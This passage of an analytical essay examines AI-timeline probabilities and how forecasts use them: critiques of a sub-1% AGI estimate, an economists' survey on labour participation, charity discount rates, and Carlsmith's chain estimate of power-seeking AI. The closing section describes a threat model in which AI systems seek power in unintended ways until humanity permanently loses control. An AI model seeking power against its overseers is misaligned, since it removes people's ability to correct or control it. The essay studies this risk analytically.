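| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry supplies enough chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Early AGI doesn't cause or advise a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
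| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The result is low mainly because of the technical steps. If the last five rows were all 100%, it would still be only 1.1%. War, pandemics and depressions together multiply the result by 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.6.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 70% chance that war does not derail transformative AGI. This includes cases where a severe war happens but doesn't delay it past the deadline. The paper collects forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, including one from six superforecasters who gave a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan a 14% chance within five years, or 36% over 15 years at a constant rate. It leans towards the low end of these forecasts, then adjusts upwards because progress in AI is expected to make war more tempting, and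 arrives at a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042. It gives such a war a 75% chance of delaying transformative AGI past the deadline, so the risk of derailment is 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%.

They treat the other disasters the same way. An influenza pandemic like that of 1918 has about an 18% chance in 20 years on one published estimate, but vaccines, luck or timing might prevent a long delay, so they put the risk of derailment by a natural pandemic at 5%. They add 5% for an engineered one. They give a depression a 10% chance over 20 years and estimate that half of depressions would cause enough delay to matter. This is the right way to account for disasters, since it counts only those severe enough and early enough to change the answer.

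Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves raise the obvious objection that anyone can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Their example is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one. But a candidate who has survived five stages is clearly stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the sixth is higher than 50%.

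They reply that they did ask, at each step, what the world would be like if the earlier steps had succeeded. They expect far more chip factories in a world on its way to AGI than they would otherwise, and also more regulation and war. They point out that the same framework gives 41% for 2100. This answers the charge that the method always gives a tiny result, but it doesn't show that they imagined the world of 2043 correctly.

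"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies conditional probabilities, so each one should assume that the earlier events have happened. Its estimate for war probably doesn't fully do this. The estimate depends heavily on Taiwan's share of chipmaking, but by that step the paper has already assumed a massive expansion of chip production, much of which could be elsewhere. When a critic raised this, co-author Ted Sanders agreed that the estimate might have stayed too close to today's distribution of factories. But raising the probability of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 90% only moves the paper's overall probability from 0.4% to 0.5%.

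A more serious objection is that the technical steps can make up for one another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that AGI needs, and a very clever AI can do more with a mediocre robot. Critics compared the method to requiring each of five random quantities to be above average when only their sum needs to be. If the quantities are independent and each is equally likely to be high or low, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%, while the chance that their sum is above average is 50%. Conditional probabilities account for correlation, but they don't help if the method requires success at all five steps when a big success at one could make up for a failure at another.

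The list also includes five setbacks that could stop AGI but no favorable events that could rescue it. One critic proposed adding an arms race between governments, an investment boom, and an expensive early AGI that solves the remaining scientific problems. If each has a 5% chance of leading to AGI in a world that would otherwise have missed it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³ = 14%, and the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders replied that he and his co-author hadn't assigned these possibilities explicit probabilities, and that doing so was very reasonable.

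The critic's 14% is too high because it doesn't apply the risks in the last five rows, such as war and regulation, to the rescued worlds. The probabilities in those rows multiply to 38%, and applying them to the rescued worlds lowers the total to about 6%. If each rescue has a 1% chance instead of 5%, the total is 1.5%. Nobody has good evidence for either the 1% or the 5%, but a result that small additions can multiply by four or fourteen doesn't deserve much confidence.

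These objections reflect a disagreement about whether AI will speed up its own development, which would make most of the steps easier at once. The paper argues that this is unlikely before AGI becomes cheap. It points out that steam engines helped miners dig the coal that powered steam engines, yet British income per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the eighteenth century. METR later estimated that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which is evidence against the paper's view of software but much weaker evidence about robots, power stations and chip factories.

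The lowest probability in the table, the 16% for running costs, depends on the paper's estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. A reader who accepts Cotra's figure of about 10^15 would raise the 16% a great deal. But even if it were 80%, and robots and chip production were both certain, the product would be only about 7%. It is hard to get above 10% without rejecting the framework itself, as the paper claims.

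The 0.4% is for AI that has already become cheap to run, gained robot bodies and spread, so it isn't an estimate of p for most disruption forecasts. A forecast of sabotage doesn't require any of these conditions. Dividing the 0.4% by the probabilities in the rows for running costs, robots, and chips and power gives 9%. If the AI also doesn't have to learn faster than people, the probability is 23%. A forecaster who used 0.4% as p would have to include all other cases, such as superhuman AI that costs $1,000 an hour, in the branch without TAI, and raise the probability of disruption there.

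The estimates for war, pandemics and depressions in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" are the least suited to reuse in other forecasts, although they look the easiest to reuse. The paper assumes that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will most likely be in the last five years, when even a short delay would push it past the deadline. It advises readers who expect earlier dates to lower these risk estimates substantially. If TAI would otherwise arrive in 2030, for example, a five-year delay caused by a war over Taiwan would still leave it arriving before 2043. The estimates may also count the same dangers twice if a forecaster takes p from a panel that was free to consider wars. Multiplying a p of 30% by 0.6 for these risks lowers it to 18%, and lowers P(D) in the running example from 22% to 17%, though the panel may already have accounted for them.

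## Disruption forecasts that use such a probability

Economists have used the probability of advanced AI to weight three scenarios in their forecasts, and changing it barely affects the result. Charity researchers have converted it into a discount on future benefits, where a change can alter the result greatly. A philosopher has used it as the first step in a chain of conditional probabilities, so the final probability changes in proportion to it.

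### Three scenarios for the economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. It described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

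- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It reviews scientific literature as well as a good doctoral student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, write novels that a publisher would accept, and run projects that last several days. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
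- **Rapid progress:** AI outperforms every freelance programmer, shortens years of research to months or days, and can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. It counts even if nobody uses it, so the scenarios allow for slow adoption. The rapid scenario would meet most definitions of transformative AI.

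On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The AI specialists gave rapid progress an average of 16%, the superforecasters 13% and the public 18%.

These are probabilities that a panel of experts will choose the scenario more often than the other two at the end of 2030. The question therefore avoids the mistake in the early LEAP report, which presented an expected share of votes as a probability. But the question also included the LEAP experts' forecast that 22.3% of panelists would choose rapid progress. Any respondents who started from that figure were starting from an expected share of votes.

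The economists then forecast growth and labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Participation was about 62% at the time. Their median forecasts were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Participation, start of 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
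| Participation, start of 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected changes with historical precedents. Growth of 3.5% is a little below the average for 1951 to 1973, and participation was last below 60% for a whole year in the 1960s. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that earlier technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, took decades to raise productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that some also doubted whether a rich country could sustain double-digit growth. It also notes that the Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, expects participation of about 62.2% in 2050. The economists' unconditional forecast is almost four points lower.

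### Putting the scenarios back together

Weighting the three forecasts for 2050 by the economists' average probabilities gives:

0.386 × 59.2% + 0.474 × 57.0% + 0.140 × 55.0% = 57.6%

The economists' own unconditional median is 58.3%. As with LEAP's medians, the two figures needn't match exactly.

Karger and colleagues used the same formula to check each person's answers for consistency. As they describe the check, however, it flagged a respondent only if the weighted and unconditional forecasts differed by more than five times the unconditional one. A respondent who forecast 58% participation would have failed only with a weighted figure of about 350%, which is impossible. A much more useful check required the unconditional forecast to lie between the lowest and highest of the three conditional ones. The researchers dropped answers that failed this check if the respondent didn't revise them.

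A gap of 0.7 percentage points matters little for forecasting participation but a lot for estimating AI's effect on it. If the slow scenario represents a world in which AI has little effect, AI lowers expected participation by 0.9 points in the unconditional forecast and by 1.6 points in the weighted one. Among 270 million American adults, those reductions amount to 2.4 million and 4.4 million people.

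The weighted forecast depends very little on the probability of rapid progress. If the other two scenarios keep their relative weights, then:

expected participation in 2050 = 58.0% − 3.0 points × p

Here p is the probability of rapid progress. Doubling p from 14% to 28% lowers participation by 0.4 percentage points, and raising p from 14% to 50% lowers participation by 1.1 percentage points.

The economists on the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Their median probability for rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, yet they forecast higher participation in 2050 (60.0% instead of 58.3%). A strong link between expecting faster AI and forecasting lower participation would be hard to reconcile with these answers. But the two surveys had different respondents, so the results don't show that expecting faster AI makes an economist more optimistic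 about work.

Unexpectedly, economists who thought rapid AI progress more likely also seem to have expected it to reduce employment less. In the main survey, those who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected participation of 56.0% in that scenario, while the rest expected 54.3%. Combining average probabilities with average effects therefore slightly overstates the expected fall in participation, which may explain part of the 0.7-point gap.

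The probability matters more for extreme outcomes. When the researchers pooled the economists' full distributions, participation below 45% in 2050 had a chance of about 14% in the rapid scenario and about 4% overall. These figures imply a chance of about 2% without rapid progress, so:

P(participation below 45%) = 0.02 + 0.12p

Doubling p, the probability that transformative AI exists by the given year, from 14% to 28% raises the forecast from about 4% to about 5.5%. A government planning for typical tax revenue could use almost any reasonable p, but one planning for a collapse in employment would need to estimate p more carefully.

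### What the scenarios leave out

The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the most striking forecasts are for 2050. Progress might be slow until 2030 and still lead to TAI by 2040, so the slow scenario is a poor substitute for the "no TAI" branch in a forecast for 2050.

This affects the paper's best-known figure, that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues subtract the participation forecast for the rapid scenario (55.0%) from that for the slow scenario (59.2%), which gives 4.2 points, or about 11 million people, and round down. If TAI exists by 2050 in all of the rapid worlds and half of the slow ones, and lowers participation equally in both, those 4.2 points reflect only a 50-point difference in the probability of TAI. The full effect of TAI would then be 4.2/0.5 = 8.4 points, or about 23 million people. The figure of one half is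 made up, but many of the forecasts in earlier sections give TAI a substantial chance of arriving between 2030 and 2050.

The conditional forecasts also depend on who answered. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the paper gives extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. This lowers the forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58.0% to 55.0%. Raising the whole group's probability of rapid progress from 0% to 100% would change the participation forecast by about the same amount.

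### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by dividing the variance of the economists' forecasts (how widely possible outcomes are spread around their average) into four parts.

The researchers fit a probability distribution to each economist's answers. They combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario, because respondents gave a full range of outcomes only for the rapid and unconditional cases. They can then separate uncertainty in each economist's mind from disagreement among economists:

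| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In forecasts of participation in 2050, disagreement about economic effects accounts for about 200 times as much variance as disagreement about AI progress. In the rapid scenario, economists who expected yearly growth of at least 5% before 2030 had a median participation forecast of 46.6% for 2050, while the others had a median of 58.0%. Most of that gap would remain even if the economists agreed on the probability of rapid progress.

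The 0.2% is so small because these economists expect AI progress to have a modest effect. Disagreement about the scenario contributes approximately:

(spread in p)² × (difference between the scenarios' average outcomes)²

The economists' probabilities of rapid progress have a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points, and their participation forecasts differ by about 3 points between the scenarios. Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress therefore moves their forecasts by about 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. The standard deviation of the whole distribution is 6.7 points, so this disagreement accounts for about 0.2% of the variance (0.3²/6.7²).

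If AI has a much larger effect, the same method gives the opposite answer. The paper gives an example with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. In this example, disagreement about the scenario accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 3%.

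The decomposition is therefore good evidence about why these economists disagree with one another, but much weaker evidence about why they disagree with people who expect explosive growth, few of whom are in the sample. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs about AI progress. They also suggest that the historical charts beside each question may have kept forecasts too close to past trends.

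Two economists may also picture different AI systems when they answer the same question. If one imagines widespread robots and the other only highly capable software, the method counts their disagreement about technology as disagreement about economics. The researchers think this had a limited effect, because the respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robots.

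Agreeing on p would resolve very little of the disagreement among these economists, so someone forecasting employment would do better to spend more time on P(D | TAI).

### A discount rate for charity

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, compares programmes that help people at different times. One programme treats children for parasitic worms, and much of its estimated value comes from their higher earnings as adults. GiveWell has to decide how much those later earnings are worth today.

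In 2022 GiveWell discounted future benefits by 4% a year, so a benefit worth $100 in 20 years counted as 100/1.04^20, or about $46. Of the four percentage points, 1.4 allowed for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that some major change would make the expected benefits irrelevant.

A proposal published that year argued that TAI is exactly this kind of change and that 1.4 points were too few. It took its probability from Cotra's revised forecast, which gave TAI a 50% chance by 2040, then 18 years away. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the hazard rate x follows from:

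(1 − x)^18 = 0.5, so x = 1 − 2^(−1/18) = 3.8%

Replacing the 1.4 points with 3.8 raises the discount rate from 4% to 6.4%. The proposal rounded this up to 7% to allow for other upheavals, such as wars and pandemics. At 7%, the estimated value of the deworming charities falls by 45–46%. The proposal also used the 2022 AI Impacts survey, whose median forecast was 37 years away. That gives a hazard rate of 1.9%, a discount rate of about 5% and a 19% fall in the charities' estimated value.

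The effect is so large because the benefits arrive late. Suppose a treated child earns a fixed extra amount each year, starting eight years after treatment and continuing for 40 years. Raising the discount rate from 4% to 7% lowers the present value of those earnings by 45%, and raising it to 5% lowers it by 19%, which matches the proposal's results. A benefit that arrives after two years loses less than 6% of its value when the rate rises from 4% to 7%. A charity evaluator that accepts the proposal would therefore shift money towards programmes that work quickly, even if its total spending stayed the same.

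The example can be repeated with newer forecasts. Of the proposal's 7%, 3.2 percentage points are for everything except TAI, and that figure stays fixed in the table.

| Source | Forecast | Hazard rate | Discount rate | Fall in value compared with 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts, spring 2026 | 40% by 2050 | 2.1% | 5.3% | 24% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | 3.8% | 7.0% | 45% |
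| Metaculus, October 2026 | 50% by November 2030 | 16% | 19% | 90% |

These forecasts are for AGI, HLMI and Metaculus's general AI, none of which is exactly TAI. Depending on the source, the value of the same treatment falls by between a quarter and nine-tenths. This calculation assumes that TAI makes the remaining benefits worthless. The economists' participation forecast was much less sensitive to p because they expected life to remain fairly similar after rapid AI progress.

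### Two problems with the discount rate

The proposal calls its constant hazard naive, since the chance of TAI probably won't be the same every year. The steady and late forecasters introduced at the beginning both have a median of 2040, but they would value charities differently. If TAI ends the benefits and the discount rate for everything else is 3.2%, the steady forecast leaves the child's extra earnings with 36% of the value they would have without TAI. The late forecast leaves them with 28%, because it makes TAI very likely by the time most of the earnings are due. For a benefit that arrives within two years, the late forecast leaves more of the value, over 98% compared with 91% under the steady one.

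A better method multiplies each year's benefit by the probability that TAI hasn't arrived by then, instead of using a single discount rate. Tristan Cook built a model of this kind in 2022. It gives more weight to programmes with quick benefits when timelines are short.

The other, more serious problem is that a discount rate implies that the benefits end when TAI arrives, but life in the poorest countries might change little for years afterwards. If TAI takes ten years to affect the people the charity helps, the same 3.8% hazard reduces the value of the extra earnings by 21% instead of 45%. If TAI takes effect immediately but leaves half of the later benefits intact, the reduction is 13%.

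The proposal's author had in mind a world that quickly moves to collapse or to economic growth of at least 20% a year, and accepted that a slow transition would weaken the conclusion. The economists forecast 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario, which is far from either outcome. Someone who accepts that forecast has no reason to treat a child's future earnings as worthless once AI becomes highly capable.

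Extra income matters less to people whom TAI has already made rich, but saving a child's life may matter more if AI lets her live a longer and better life. For a programme that saves lives within a couple of years, it makes more sense to discount for the chance of human extinction or a global catastrophe than for the arrival of TAI. Using one discount rate for both income programmes and life-saving programmes would hide this difference.

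### A flat discount of 40%

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, uses a simpler adjustment in a model that divides donations among causes. It reduces the estimated value of work on animal welfare, biological risks and nuclear weapons by 40%, because changes in AI could make today's efforts in those areas irrelevant. The modeller based this figure on judgement and on informal conversations with several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies.

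A discount of 40% could come from very different beliefs. One person might give TAI a 50% chance of arriving in the relevant period and expect it to destroy 80% of the work's value. Another might give it an 80% chance and expect it to destroy 50%. If new evidence made TAI certain, the first should raise the discount to 80% and the second only to 50%. Since the model contains only the product of the probability and the loss, it can't be updated properly when timelines change.

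A flat discount also doesn't depend on when a project's benefits arrive. At the 3.8% hazard used for GiveWell, TAI would have a 40% chance of arriving within about 13 years. If TAI made all later benefits worthless, a 40% discount would be right for a project whose benefits arrive in 13 years, too high for one whose benefits arrive next year, and too low for one whose benefits take 30 years. The modeller recognised this problem and thought that modelling the size of the effect separately from its probability, with different periods for each cause, might improve the model more than a better estimate of the 40%.

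The case for discounting each cause separately, rather than applying the same discount to all of them, is strongest for biological risks. An AI system might cause a catastrophe by helping to create a pathogen, so stocks of protective equipment could become more useful as AI improves. Researchers who work on pandemics might also find it easier to adapt to a world with advanced AI than people who campaign for farm animals.

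In this model, the exact figure had little effect on the main decision. Raising the discount from 40% to 90% didn't substantially change the amount for animal welfare or move much more money to AI. It did reduce the total for global catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applies to biological and nuclear work. An informal estimate is good enough when the decision stays the same across such a wide range, though with a different set of causes the decision might depend more on the figure.

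### A chain that begins with advanced AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of a much worse disruption in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. In this disruption, AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and people permanently lose control of them. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect their chances of success.

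Each probability in his chain assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
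| This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Only the first step is about timelines. Carlsmith's 65% is a personal judgement, but it is close to other forecasts of the time. Interpolating between the Bio Anchors figures for 2050 and 2100 with a constant hazard rate gives about 62% for affordable transformative AI by 2070.

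The other five probabilities multiply to 7.9%. Since this kind of catastrophe can't happen without the AI, the "no AI" branch of the formula is zero, and the result is simply:

P(catastrophe by 2070) = 0.079 × p

Any percentage error in p causes the same percentage error in the forecast. Cotra's 2022 revision implies a p of about 86% for 2070, which would raise Carlsmith's result from 5.1% to 6.8%. Even certainty that the systems will be possible would raise the result only to 7.9%.

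In 2022 Carlsmith increased his overall estimate to more than 10%. Shorter timelines alone can't explain the increase, because the product would be below 8% even if the first step were 100%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later steps, or stopped relying on the exact product.

Critics of this chain, like critics of the ten steps to 0.4%, object that a long list of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. The chain is sensitive to small, consistent biases. If Carlsmith's odds for every step should be doubled, his 40% becomes 57%, his 65% becomes 79%, and so on. The product then rises from 5% to about 18%. If the odds should be halved instead, it falls to 0.9%. Neither correction makes any single step look absurd, but the two results differ by a factor of about 20.

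This is a reason to distrust the precision of the 5%, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too low. A forecaster who is too impressed by a vivid story can just as easily overstate each conditional probability. She can test the chain by estimating the final event directly, or by merging several steps, and comparing the answers. If she puts the combined probability of the last five steps at 20%, but gets 8% by multiplying their separate probabilities, she needs to work out which judgement she believes.

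The date of arrival can affect the later steps as well as the first. If the systems arrive early, researchers have less time to learn how to make them safe. Suppose the 65% consists of a 25% chance of early arrival and a 40% chance of late arrival, and the remaining steps have a combined probability of 12% after early arrival and 5.3% after late arrival. The total is still 5.1%. New evidence then raises the chance of early arrival to 50% and lowers the chance of late arrival to 25%. Multiplying the new total of 75% by the old 7.9% for the remaining steps gives 5.9%, but calculating the two cases separately gives 7.3%. The first result is lower because it includes the higher chance of arrival by 2070 but not the extra danger of earlier arrival.
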